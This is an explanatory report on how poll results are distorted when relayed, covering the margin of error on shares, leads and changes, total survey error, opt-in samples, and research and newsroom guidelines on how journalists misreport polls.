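# How language models distort numerical and ranked evidence when relaying polls

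## What does a poll result tell you, and how exactly?

In an opinion poll, a pollster interviews a few hundred or a few thousand people to estimate what a much larger population thinks or how it would vote. Most people never read the pollster's own release. They learn the result from a news story, a poll aggregator (a website that collects polls from many firms and often averages them), or, now, a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In this report, "relaying a poll" means restating the findings of an existing poll, as a chatbot can do when someone asks who is ahead in an election. Predicting an election and having a model play the part of voters are separate tasks with different problems.

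A chatbot can copy every figure in a poll correctly and still mislead, because a one-sentence answer easily omits the limits on what the percentages show. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 voters in a country with four parties. Party A gets 34%, party B 32%, party C 12% and party D 11%, and the remaining 11% are undecided. In the pollster's previous poll, also of 1,000 people, A had 31% and B had 33%. These results support the obvious headline, that A has surged past B, much less than they seem to.

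### The margin on one percentage

A second sample of 1,000 voters, drawn on the same day in the same way, would give slightly different percentages. Sampling error is the difference, due to chance, between a sample's result and the true figure for the whole population. You can calculate its likely size from the number of interviews.

Score each respondent 1 for choosing party A and 0 for anything else. The average score is A's share, p, and the individual scores have a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n people drawn independently divides that variance by n, so the typical chance error in the share (its standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). In a large sample about 95% of chance errors fall within 1.96 standard errors on either side. That range is the margin of error. Pollsters usually publish a single margin for the whole poll and work it out at p = 0.5, where the formula gives its largest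 value:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a margin of 3 points means that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should be within 3 points of the true value. The other five or so would miss by more, by chance.

The published margin of 3.1 points is the largest the formula gives for any share in the full sample. It gives 2.9 points for A's 34% and 2.0 for C's 12%. But if the pollster reports how the 150 youngest respondents would vote, the margin on a share near 50% is 8 points, and a reader who applies the 3.1 to that group will trust the result far too much.

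### The margin on a lead and on a change

Most people read an election poll to find out who is ahead, which depends on the gap between two parties' shares. The gap has a wider margin of error than either share because a sample that happens to include too many party A voters probably also includes too few party B voters, and both errors inflate A's lead.

The same scoring trick gives the formula. Score each respondent +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for anything else. The average score is now the lead, p1 − p2. The average of the squared scores is p1 + p2, since both +1 and −1 square to 1, and subtracting the square of the average leaves a variance of p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)². For the invented poll the margin of error on the lead is therefore:

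1.96 × √((0.34 + 0.32 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.050, or 5.0 points.

A leads by 2 points, and the margin of error on that lead is 5.0 points. The true position could reasonably be anything from B ahead by 3 to A ahead by 7. Even a 4-point lead, which is larger than the published margin of 3.1, would be within the margin of error for the lead.

Many people double the published margin as a shortcut, which here would give 6.2. *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls* (Franklin, 2002) shows that doubling is right only when every respondent picks one of the two leading options. Undecided voters and supporters of other parties shrink the true margin, sometimes enough that a lead exceeds it. In a 2007 poll of 735 North Carolina Republicans, Rudy Giuliani led Newt Gingrich by 31% to 25%. Doubling gives a margin of 7.2 points, which suggests the 6-point lead could be noise. The proper formula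 gives 5.4 points, so the lead is larger than the margin.

Changes between polls need their own margins too. Two separate samples have independent errors, so their variances add. A went from 31% to 34%, and the margin on that rise is:

1.96 × √((0.34 × 0.66 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 1,000) = 0.041, or 4.1 points.

A rise of 3 points with a margin of error of 4.1 could be no rise at all. The most dramatic story in the poll, that A has overtaken B, depends on the swing in the lead, which is even less certain. B was 2 points ahead and A is now 2 points ahead, a swing of 4 points, but adding the variances of the two leads gives a margin of 7.1, the widest in the poll.

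### "Within the margin" does not mean "tied"

Journalists who know about margins of error often overcorrect and call a lead like A's a "statistical tie". The *Globe and Mail* did so in August 2004, when a poll of the US presidential race had John Kerry on 49% and George W. Bush on 47%. Washington Monthly's *MARGIN OF ERROR* objected that 95% has no special status as a cutoff, and that the margin in the story applied to each candidate's share, not to the gap between them. Readers want to know the probability that the leader is really ahead.

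For the invented poll, the formulas above give A's lead a standard error of 2.6 points. A lead of 2 points is therefore 0.78 standard errors above zero, and about 78% of a normal curve centered on that lead lies above zero (the matching digits are a coincidence). If sampling error is the only source of error and we have no prior view of the race, the probability that A is truly ahead is about 78%. That is well above 50%, though well short of the usual 95% standard.

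The 78% probability that A is ahead assumes no prior view. The previous poll had B ahead by the same 2 points. Someone convinced that no voter has changed their mind since then should pool the two polls. The combined 2,000 interviews put A and B level at 32.5% each, so the probability that A is ahead drops to 50%. Someone who thinks opinion has shifted a good deal will give the older poll little weight and stay closer to 78%. You can't tell from the new poll alone which of them is right.

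### Total error

The arithmetic above assumes that the pollster draws names at random from the whole electorate and that everyone answers, which no pollster achieves. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016), the professional body of US pollsters, works through the same 3.1-point calculation in its guidance on precision and warns that the resulting margin of error is too small in many surveys, if not most.

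One reason is that pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily than others to match the population on traits such as age and education. This makes the estimates more variable. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, estimate that the margin of error for some leading polls should be about 30% larger to account for weighting. That would raise the invented poll's margin from 3.1 to 4.0 points and the margin on A's lead from 5.0 to 6.5. Most pollsters in their data skipped the correction. Of 96 polls on the 2012 Senate races, only 19 reported a margin larger than the textbook formula gives.

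The bigger problem is error that doesn't come from random sampling. The list the sample is drawn from may leave people out. Supporters of one side may be less willing to answer, or the wording of a question may tilt the replies. Election pollsters also have to guess which respondents will vote, and that guess alone can move a result by several points. In 2016 the *New York Times* gave the raw data from one Florida poll to four other groups of pollsters. According to HuffPost, their results ranged from Hillary Clinton ahead by 4 points to Donald Trump ahead by 1. They all used the same interviews, so sampling error couldn't explain any of the spread.

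Total error covers all the ways a poll can miss the truth, including sampling error. It can be measured for election polls because they can be compared with the actual vote count. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did this for the Republican share of the two-party vote, using 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins imply. That is the size of a typical miss, whereas a 95% margin would be nearer 7 points. The polls' 95% intervals contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

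They then split the error into scatter and bias. In their model, each poll's result scatters around a centre, which may itself differ from the true vote. The scatter comes from sampling and from differences of method between firms. The bias is the gap between the centre and the true vote, and all the polls of one race share it. Its average size was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Over the whole period the errors centred on roughly zero, so the bias didn't consistently favour either party and no one could have subtracted it in advance.

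Averaging many polls helps less than people expect because it cancels the scatter but not the bias the polls share. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the final average at the aggregator Silver Bulletin had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points in the national House vote. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, compared that with a result of roughly 13. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points across the races with nearly complete counts, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. He attributes most of the miss to pollsters' models of who would vote. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, stressed that the averages did get the overall direction right. But Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*,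 listed two contests, for governor of Texas and for a South Carolina Senate seat, in which the candidate who led the final average lost.

AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) put the average error in the gap between the two main parties at 3.3 points in 2024, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. In all three years the polls leaned too far towards the Democrats. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 with certified results and found that 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin of error on the lead, compared with an expected 5%.

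A popular way to turn this into a number for a single poll is to double the published margin. Both AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, a guide for the public, and Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) offer this as a rule of thumb. For the invented poll, doubling would widen the margin on A's lead to about 10 points and lower the probability that A is ahead from 78% to about 65%.

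Doubling the margin is only a rough rule, though. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog of Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 study, objected that bias does not shrink as samples grow, so doubling understates the error of huge careless polls and overstates that of small careful ones. Gelman agreed that doubling is not a general principle. Mean square error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so if the invented poll has a bias of 2 points on A's share, its typical total error is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points. Quadrupling the interviews to 4,000 halves the published margin but reduces the total error only to 2.1 points.

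Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, proposed another measure, the "total margin of error", which is the square root of the largest mean square error a poll could have once bias is counted along with variance. The British Polling Council requires its members to state that a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of being within 4 points of the poll's estimate and a 2 in 3 chance of being within 2, based on how final polls at British general elections since 2001 turned out. If the invented poll were British, A would most likely be between 30% and 38% and B between 28% and 36%. The Council's statement seems the most usable answer for a many-party race, since it describes one party's share directly and needs no formula. But it summarizes past elections and is of little use for judging a poll taken a year before the vote. The American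 figures come from essentially two-party contests, but *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has since adapted the 2018 method to 5,240 German polls.

Trends are more reliable than levels. As Shirani-Mehr and colleagues noted, a pollster's bias cancels out of the difference between two polls if it is the same in both. A's 3-point rise may therefore contain less total error than A's 2-point lead, provided the pollster changed nothing between the polls. Polls on issues such as taxes or abortion usually can't be checked against a count, so researchers mostly have to infer the size of their total error from elections. Issue polls of all adults at least don't depend on a guess about turnout.

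### When the sample is opt-in

Many online polls don't use a random sample. People join through advertisements, reward sites or their own sign-up, and the pollster selects and weights respondents from those who join. Pollsters call these opt-in or non-probability samples. The 3.1-point margin of error was derived for n people drawn independently from the population, which these samples are not. The formula still gives a number for 1,000 volunteers, but it is not obvious what that number measures.

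AAPOR once called a margin of sampling error for opt-in polls "misleading", but softened its position in 2015. The pollster Gary Langer still quotes the earlier wording to argue against the practice, and in *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) told colleagues to avoid claiming such a margin. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), pollsters with an opt-in sample may give a measure of precision only if they define it and describe in detail the model behind it, how they checked the model's assumptions and how they calculated the measure. Otherwise they must state that the sample is non-probability and that they provide no such measure.

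Pollsters who publish a margin of error justify it in different ways. AP VoteCast, a large election survey that includes opt-in respondents, argues that its statistical adjustment leaves the estimates approximately unbiased. CHIP50, an academic survey of the fifty US states, acknowledges that confidence intervals are "technically inappropriate" for its sample but reports them because doing so is common practice.

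The better argument for opt-in polls is that random samples are no longer very random. Response rates in US telephone polls fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, so pollsters who use random samples also have to assume that weighting has fixed the difference between people who answer and people who don't. AAPOR said in 2016 that researchers with either kind of sample generally rely on their estimates being approximately unbiased. But the assumption seems to fail more badly for opt-in polls. Pew Research Center reports that their errors may be twice as large on average, and Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, describes bogus respondents, some of them AI-run bots, who particularly distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. He grants that some opt-in pollsters have decent records, though their methods are often too opaque for outsiders to tell why.

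How the pollster recruited the sample is therefore part of the result. If the invented poll used a random sample, 5.0 points is a fair minimum for the margin of error on A's lead. If it used an opt-in sample, the pollster may not have published a margin, in which case someone else must have added the 5.0.

### Three ways to distort the result

Someone relaying the invented poll can mislead readers by leaving out a limitation they need to judge the result. This error, called omitted uncertainty, can occur even when every figure is correct, as in "A new poll puts party A on 34% and party B on 32%." A reader who isn't told that the gap has a margin of error of 5 points, or that 11% of respondents are undecided, will take a small difference for a settled one.

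Unsupported ordering means stating that one option is ahead of another, or has overtaken it, when the poll cannot establish the order. It also includes reversing the pollster's published order. "Party A has overtaken party B" is an example because it requires that A was really behind before and is really ahead now, and each gap is 2 points with a margin of error of about 5. It would be accurate to write that more respondents chose A than B this time, because that describes the 1,000 people in the sample. The same mistake is easy to make with C and D, which are one point apart.

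Invented precision is giving a figure, or a degree of exactness, that the source does not contain or support. "Party A has a 78% chance of winning the election" would be an example. The 78% is the chance that A was ahead among voters on the days of the interviews, if sampling error is the only source of doubt. The calculation is correct, which makes the mistake tempting, but it leaves out bias, undecided voters, the weeks left in the campaign and the way votes turn into seats.

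## How do journalists misreport polls?

Reporters were omitting margins of error and announcing doubtful leads long before people could ask chatbots about polls. During the contest for the 2020 Democratic nomination, the television host Joe Scarborough told viewers that Joe Biden had fallen to fourth place in Iowa. His co-host Willie Geist then mentioned in passing that, given the poll's margin of error, the race was "statistically" a four-way tie, according to KUT, an Austin radio station.

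Researchers have compared thousands of news stories with the polls behind them. They have mostly counted how often the stories omit uncertainty or make unsupported claims about who is ahead or who has gained. Invented precision hardly appears in their results, perhaps because a reporter who has the pollster's table has little reason to make up a figure.

### Stable polls, dramatic headlines

The most complete study is *Transforming Stability into Change* (Larsen and Fazekas, 2020), which includes all 487 regular polls on voting intention that eight firms carried out in Denmark between the general elections of 2011 and 2015. The outlets in the study never reported 75 of these polls. Larsen and Fazekas collected 4,147 articles about the other 412 from nine newspapers, the newspapers' websites and the sites of two television companies. Without the unreported polls, you can't tell whether the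 news is dramatic because opinion moved or because editors passed over the dull polls.

Larsen and Fazekas compared each poll with the same firm's previous one and found that in 82% of polls, none of eight parties had changed by more than the margin of error for the difference between the two polls. Even the other 18% may contain little real movement. If the tests for the eight parties were independent, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag at least one change in about a third of polls by chance alone.

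Yet 58% of the articles reported in the title that a party or bloc had gained or lost support, and 86% didn't mention uncertainty at all. (Three assistants coded 500 articles by hand, and a trained classifier labelled the others. The classifier was right about 84% of the time on titles and 98% on uncertainty.) Larsen and Fazekas didn't check each title against the party it named, so these percentages aren't error rates. But the size of the change in a poll made no significant difference to whether the title reported one, which is hard to explain if reporters were responding to the evidence.

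Polls showing larger changes did get more coverage. Larsen and Fazekas measured a poll's volatility as half the sum of all parties' gains and losses, ignoring the signs, so a party that takes 3 points from a rival produces a volatility of 3. They estimate that a poll with a volatility of 4.9, one standard deviation above the average, got 9.4 articles, while a poll with a volatility of 1.8, one standard deviation below, got 5.7. They call this close to twice as many, though the ratio is 1.65. The pattern held among the 392 polls without a significant change for any party, so editors were largely responding to noise.

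However, change wasn't the main reason outlets covered a poll. According to the same models, an outlet published about seven times as many articles on a poll if it had an agreement with the polling firm. Polls in the three weeks before a local or European election got about three times as many articles as polls at other times.

### How selection and wording compound

Journalists' preference for polls that moved would be fairly harmless if their articles warned readers about it. Suppose ten firms each poll 1,000 people twice while party A's true support stays at 34%. The largest of the ten changes will typically be about 4 points, from chance alone. If reporters write up only that change, without a warning, readers will be told of a surge or a slump that never happened. The firm's next poll will probably move back by about 2 points, which reporters can write up as another change.

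Checking the margin of error doesn't fully solve this, because the 95% assumes the poll was picked before its result was known. The chance that at least one of the ten changes exceeds its own 95% margin is about 40%, so a careful reporter can find that the most dramatic change is significant and still mislead readers.

Danish journalists were most likely to report the polls with the most noise, and their articles about those polls were the least likely to mention uncertainty. Compared with articles about polls one standard deviation below average volatility, articles about polls one standard deviation above it had about two-thirds lower odds of mentioning uncertainty and about 50% higher odds of quoting a politician, academic or commentator. Larsen and Fazekas controlled for whether any party's change was statistically significant, so the missing caveats can't be explained by bigger changes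 being more reliable.

Misreporting of polls should be relatively mild in Denmark, which has a fairly neutral press and had no general election campaign in the period studied. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Zoltán Fazekas publishes new book* (2021), the two researchers have since found the same dynamics in British coverage.

In 2008, American television networks made a fairly settled presidential race look open, which is the opposite of declaring a false leader. Kathleen Searles, Martha Humphries Ginn and Jonathan Nickens compared all the public national polls from the last five months of the race with those mentioned on six networks between 6 and 10 p.m. They report in Good Authority's *Here's another reason not to trust TV news reports about election polls* that the networks favoured polls showing Barack Obama and John McCain close together, and also gave disproportionate time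 to a few extreme ones. Obama led the RealClearPolitics average on 144 of the 154 days.

The three researchers also found, in a 2017 post for Oxford University Press, that polls showing larger changes in margin tended to air more often. They measured each change using a moving average of the last four margins. Collins's *How Does the Media Choose Which Election Polls to Cover?* reports that the heavily covered polls also tended to show far more swing voters than the polling average suggested. A network could have reported every figure correctly and still given viewers a skewed selection of polls, and a chatbot that takes its polls from the news would presumably start from the same selection.

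### Checking the claims one by one

Louwerse and van Dijk (2021), in *Reporting the polls*, tested individual claims, which the main Danish study did not do. They examined Dutch newspapers and two television news websites in the five weeks before the 2010, 2012 and 2017 elections. For every statement that one party was bigger than another, or that a party had gained or lost support, they calculated whether the difference was statistically significant. They found that 43% of the comparisons between parties and 65% of the claims about change were unjustified. If a reporter noted a change but added that it wasn't significant, they counted the claim as correct.

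In 43% of the claims that one party was bigger than another, the lead was not statistically significant at the 95% level. Many of those leads were probably real, like party A's in the invented poll. However, Louwerse and van Dijk treated the polls as random samples, even though most came from online panels that weren't fully random. More of the claims would have failed a test that included total error.

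The higher figure for changes makes sense, because small movements between polls are common. Dutch polls are usually reported in seats, and parliament has 150, so one seat is only two thirds of a percentage point. Reporters still wrote sentences like "Party A is on 20–24 seats, one more than in the previous poll, when it was on 19–23."

In *News Reporting of Opinion Polls*, Bhatti and Pedersen (2016) examined whether Danish journalists' claims about differences in support were statistically justified. They concluded, as quoted by Louwerse and van Dijk, that journalists took "statistical noise as meaningful variation". Louwerse and van Dijk also summarise Larson's 2003 study of US network news during the 2000 election, which found that journalists misinterpreted the margin of error in half of the reports that gave one. For example, they announced that a candidate led when the lead was inside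 the margin. Pétry and Bastien found similar errors in Canadian coverage of the 2008 election, especially in stories about a party's rise or fall.

Some journalists also give reasons for a party's rise or fall in the polls. *Under the influence?* (Oleskog Tryggvason, 2021), a doctoral thesis, examined this practice in Swedish coverage. According to a press release on the science news service idw, the material was all the headline reports in which *Dagens Nyheter*, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Expressen* presented their own polls in 2010/11 and 2014/15. In more than half of the cases where a journalist gave a reason, such as the party leader's performance in a debate, the change could have been sampling error.

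An explanation probably misleads readers more than a bare "up 2 points", because it gives them a reason to believe the movement was real. It may also affect later coverage. Oleskog Tryggvason found that parties with good poll coverage tended to get more favourable treatment in later stories about other things. If many of the rises in the polls were noise, some of that treatment had no basis in public opinion.

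### Has coverage improved?

The best evidence that poll reporting has improved comes from the Netherlands. Among articles mainly about a poll, 2 of 34 gave a margin of error in 2010, 35 of 124 in 2012 and 24 of 37 in 2017. The numbers are small, and part of the rise came from a new poll aggregator, the Peilingwijzer, which publishes ranges of seats. But claims about change were also far more likely to be correct in 2017 than in 2010, even after Louwerse and van Dijk allowed for how the pollster presented its uncertainty. Either reporters had become more careful, or more voters had switched parties and there were more real changes to report. Claims about which party was bigger did not improve in the same way.

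*Mediernes formidling af meningsmålinger*, a study of 424 Danish articles from the elections of 2005 to 2011, also found that the press got better at describing how polls were done. Both studies end well before the polling failures of 2016 and 2020 could have fully affected newsrooms.

*According to the Polls…* (Beckers, 2021) analysed every evening news item on ABC, CBS and NBC in the last two months of the 2020 US campaign. When the networks reported a specific result, they often gave the margin of error. But half of all their references to election polls were what Beckers calls diffuse, meaning that the journalist just mentioned "the polls", so viewers couldn't tell which polls were meant or what their margins of error were.

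Evidence from 2022 onwards is mostly professional opinion, since counts comparable to the Danish and Dutch ones are scarce. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported a reckoning among journalists and "a lot more humility in 2024", with probability forecasts much less prominent than in 2016. An expert interviewed by Poynter (2024) after the 2024 election was more critical. The expert thought the frequency and nature of poll coverage deserved some of the blame for the public's disappointment, and wanted to drop the terms "polls" and "margin of error" from election predictions.

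Opt-in polls have become more common, and reporters can overlook the problems with their methods too. Kohler and Post (2023), in *Pulp Science?*, cite three headlines from leading German outlets, including the claim that a third of young men find violence against women "acceptable". All three were based on opt-in online panels, and only one drew criticism. *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026), a statement by the committee of the European Survey Research Association, links the spread of such surveys to more coverage without adequate scrutiny of their methods. Pak (2025) adds that cheap publishing platforms have multiplied the outlets, and "pseudo-outlets", that decide which polls people see. Reporters seem to state the margin of error more often than they used to, but there is much less evidence that they have become better at using it.

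### Why do they do it?

The usual explanation for why journalists misreport polls is news value. Larsen and Fazekas quote the political scientist Murray Goot, who argued that the press has to play up small differences because its only alternative is to report that nothing has changed, which is "no news at all". The Danish results on which polls get reported fit this explanation well, since the preference for volatile polls didn't vary between outlets or polling firms. American television's preference for both close races and big jumps fits it too. Oleskog Tryggvason likewise blames a "media logic of not missing a potential story".

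Most of the evidence that news value explains misreporting is equally good evidence for innumeracy, because an editor who sincerely believes that a 3-point rise is real will also put it on the front page. In 2004 Columbia Journalism Review listed mistakes with the margin of error at CNN, *Time*, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press, and attributed them to a general misunderstanding of the concept, made worse by competition. Other research that Louwerse and van Dijk cite found high maths anxiety among journalists. Larson's result seems to me the strongest evidence for innumeracy, because a reporter who states the margin and then contradicts it isn't hiding anything.

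Innumeracy alone should also make reporters miss real changes. Content analyses can't easily test this because they start from published claims. In *Coverage of Public Opinion Polls* (2024), 51 journalists acknowledged that poll coverage often contains errors, and many named both individual and structural causes.

Deadlines are the least convincing explanation, although none of these studies measured time pressure directly. Round-the-clock news needs a steady supply of material, which polls provide. The Danish study of 2005 to 2011 found more information about methods in newspaper articles than online, as you would expect if deadlines were the problem. But Dutch television news websites gave the margin of error more often than tabloid newspapers did, and longer articles were no more likely to give it than short ones. The Swedish newspapers were presenting their own polls, so they almost certainly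 knew the results were coming.

The last explanation is that journalists follow the pollster. Meyer (1990) counted passivity among the traditions of journalism that make statistical work hard to accept. A passive reporter waits for others to produce the news and passes it on, and so is unlikely to retest a pollster's claim. In Pétry and Bastien's Canadian data, whenever the pollster misread a change between two polls, the journalists did too. Reporters also repeat pollsters' omissions. Dominitz and Manski complain in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that the media "parrot" a margin of error that covers only sampling error, but pollsters rarely give them any other.

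Larsen and Fazekas argue that journalists don't mainly rely on material from their partner polling firms, because the same bias appears at every outlet, including those without a partner. I don't think this settles the matter, because an outlet without a partner can still copy a press release or another paper's story. In their results, outlets reporting a partner's poll were somewhat more likely to mention uncertainty and less likely to mention change in the title, so contact with the pollster may even improve the reporting.

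The Dutch study suggests that reporters depend heavily on how the pollster presents the result. When the source gave ranges in its headline figures, the estimated probability that a news report mentioned the margin of error was 74%. When the source stated the margin conventionally, often in small print at the end of its report, the probability was only 7%, about the same as the 6% when it gave no margin at all. Ranges also made comparisons between parties much more likely to be correct, presumably because anyone can see that 15–19 seats overlaps with 17–21, but claims about change were not significantly more likely to be correct. The ranges may not explain all of the improvement, because the source that gave them was the Peilingwijzer, which Louwerse himself runs, and more careful newsrooms may have preferred it.

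## What do guidelines ask of reporters, and do readers benefit?

Pollsters' associations and news organisations have written rules for reporting polls, and a reporter who followed all of them would make few of the errors that researchers counted in Denmark and the Netherlands. The most detailed rules are in the Associated Press's *For Newsrooms* (2018), the polls chapter of a stylebook that many American newsrooms follow. AAPOR publishes a short checklist, *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*. ESOMAR/WAPOR (2014), a joint guideline from the world associations for market research and public opinion research, is mainly about what pollsters should publish, but it also covers how clients and the media present the results. The BBC wrote its own rules for the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

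Together, these organisations ask reporters to disclose how the pollster made the poll, qualify the figures, word comparisons correctly and give some context.

### Disclosure, qualification and context

ESOMAR/WAPOR want a range of facts published with every poll, including who carried it out and who paid for it, the population the sample represents, the number of interviews, the dates, the sampling and interview methods, any weighting, the share of "don't know" answers and the wording of the questions. They accept that much of this won't fit in a newspaper and let pollsters put it on a website. Radio and television reports only have to cover who conducted and sponsored the poll, and when and how the interviews took place. AAPOR also tells journalists to check the order of the questions, since an earlier question can influence the answers to a later one.

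Several organisations want reporters to drop a poll if the pollster won't supply the facts about it. The European Survey Research Association (ESRA) says journalists should not report results unless they know who could have been in the sample, how the pollster selected respondents, how many people it invited and how many took part. The British Polling Council's *Opinion Polls*, a guide for journalists built around five questions, warns that trusting the press release can often look like the most attractive option.

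Qualifying a result mostly means giving the margin of error. AP requires it in any story about a random-sample poll, and wants reporters to avoid overstating accuracy because the total error may be larger than that margin. Reporters should leave out subgroups of fewer than 100 people, for which the margin on a share near 50% would be about 10 points. They should also round shares to whole numbers, since a decimal implies more precision than sampling allows. But rounding can move each share by up to half a point, so a published lead of 2 points could be anything from 1 to 3 in the pollster's table.

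ESRA objects to the blanket claim that "the statistical error is approximately 3%", because the margin varies from one result to the next. Its statement includes a chart from a German poll of December 2022, shown with and without margins of error. The chart shows how many supporters of each party thought the country could not cope with more refugees. ESRA asks journalists whether they would stress the gap between the Left and the Social Democrats after seeing both versions.

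Undecided voters are a separate source of uncertainty in the result. ESOMAR/WAPOR want the undecided share published in all pre-election polls and say that its importance "cannot be overstated". In the invented poll, 11% are undecided, more than five times A's lead. The ESOMAR/WAPOR guideline requires sampling error to be reported only for exit polls, so a pollster could meet the publication requirements for an ordinary poll without giving a margin of error.

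The rules on context concern how much weight a single poll deserves. AP prefers a summary of several recent polls, or their trend, to one poll alone. A reporter may attribute a difference between two polls to a change in opinion only if both used the same method and question wording. ESRA also addresses how journalists choose which polls to report, a choice that distorted the Danish coverage. It says they should ask whether a result would still be newsworthy if it were not surprising, and be especially cautious if not.

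### AP's wording for leads

Only AP tells reporters exactly which words to use for a lead of a given size. If the gap is more than twice the published margin of error, one candidate "is leading". If it is one to two times the margin, the candidate is "apparently leading" or "slightly ahead". If it is smaller than the margin, the race is "close" or "about even". Adams reports in *Polls Are Ever-Important* that Emily Swanson, AP's polling editor, taught the same three steps to a group of journalists.

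The published margin of error in the invented poll is 3.1 points, so AP's thresholds are 3.1 and 6.2 points. A leads B by 2 points, so a reporter following AP would write that the two parties are about even. The same applies to C and D, which are one point apart.

The table shows how the wording would change if A's lead were larger but A and B still had 66% between them. The probabilities account only for sampling error and assume no prior view of the race.

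| A's lead | AP's wording | Larger than the exact margin on the lead (5.0)? | Probability that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | close, about even | no | 78% |
| 4 points | apparently leading, slightly ahead | no | 94% |
| 5.5 points | apparently leading, slightly ahead | yes | 98% |
| 7 points | leading | yes | over 99% |

A lead of 5.5 points passes the usual 95% test, which requires 5.0 points here. AP would still have the reporter hedge, because its threshold is twice the published margin, or 6.2 points.

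To see when doubling is accurate, divide the formula for the margin on a lead by the formula for the published margin. The sample size cancels, and in a close race the ratio is about 2 × √(p1 + p2), where p1 and p2 are the shares of the two options. The ratio reaches 2 only in the case Franklin described, where the two options take all the answers. If they take 90%, the ratio is 1.9, so doubling overstates the margin by only about 5%. At 66% it falls to 1.62, and 1.62 × 3.1 gives the 5.0. Doubling works well for an American race with two candidates and few undecided voters, but badly for most elections with many parties.

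Pew Research Center describes the margin on a lead as "generally about twice" the margin for one candidate. AAPOR gives journalists a better rule, that a candidate usually needs to be ahead by 1.5 to 2 times the margin. By the formula above, that range fits any close race in which the two leaders together have at least 56% of the answers. *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls* (2013) proposed an alternative measure of sampling error designed for judging the gap between two candidates.

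Doubling the margin of error is most misleading for small parties. Suppose party C had 15% and party D had 10%. The exact margin of error on C's 5-point lead is 3.1 points. The probability that C is ahead is over 99%, but AP's wording would still be "apparently leading".

Excess caution may not do much harm, though, because all these margins cover only sampling error. A rough allowance for total error widens the margin on the lead to about 10 points. Even a 7-point lead for A would fall inside that margin, and the probability that A is ahead would be about 91%. AP's thresholds may therefore be too lenient for a poll's total error, although they are too strict for sampling error alone.

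A more serious weakness is that AP's three steps apply only to gaps within one poll. For changes between polls, AP requires the same method and wording but sets no minimum size for the change. A reporter could follow that rule and still write that A has risen by 3 points, although the margin of error on the rise is 4.1. Dutch reporters also went wrong most often when reporting changes. Pew Research Center does cover changes, with an example in which a candidate's lead grows from 5 points to 8 and the margin on that shift is 8. If the reporter applies AP's steps to both polls, they do at least prevent the claim that A has overtaken B, because the parties were "about even" each time.

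### Where the guidelines disagree

Organisations disagree about what to call a lead that is within the margin of error. AP bans "statistical dead heat" as inaccurate if there is any difference between the candidates, but accepts "essentially tied" for very close races. Pew Research Center says news reports use "a statistical tie" for a race too close to call. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, gives the example of a candidate who is 2 points ahead in a poll with a 3-point margin of error, and advises writing that it is too close to tell who leads.

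Most readers probably miss AP's fine distinction between a dead heat and an essential tie. All of these phrases leave out which side is more likely to be ahead. In a column for Poynter (2020), a former *Los Angeles Times* editor argued that journalists should have called the 2016 presidential race too close to call when a final poll had Hillary Clinton ahead of Donald Trump by 46% to 43%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. If sampling error was the only problem, that poll implied about an 81% chance that Clinton was ahead in the popular vote. She did win it, but she lost the election in the Electoral College, which a national poll doesn't measure. A reporter can show which side is more likely to be ahead by giving both shares next to the cautious phrase, as in "Parties A and B are about even, on 34% and 32%."

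The disagreement over opt-in polls matters more, because a reporter can't follow all the advice at once. AAPOR tells journalists not to report error margins for non-probability samples, yet a pollster who meets the conditions in AAPOR's code may publish a measure of precision for one. Some pollsters call this figure a "credibility interval", a range that depends on a statistical model. In *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012), AAPOR urged caution in interpreting it and stressed that it is not the familiar margin of sampling error.

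ESRA says that standard margins of error cannot be calculated for non-probability samples, although researchers can estimate a margin under specific assumptions. It also tells journalists to always require margins of error alongside results. The simplest way to comply is to avoid opt-in polls, which ESRA says to treat with "the utmost skepticism". ESOMAR and WAPOR were less skeptical in 2014, when they wrote that online surveys had matched the accuracy of traditional methods, while acknowledging that such surveys were controversial.

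AP has moved towards accepting opt-in polls. In 2018 its general test was whether a poll surveyed a random sample, but it allowed some opt-in polls after careful scrutiny. A later version of AP's polling entry, in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*, requires a poll to be representative, "usually" through random sampling.

A reporter who omits the margin of error for an opt-in poll needs to replace it with another caveat. Otherwise, the poll will look more exact than one reported with a margin, even though its result is less certain. Reporters can use the statement in AP's 2018 text that surveys of volunteers have no single established method of estimating error but are "still subject to error, uncertainty and bias".

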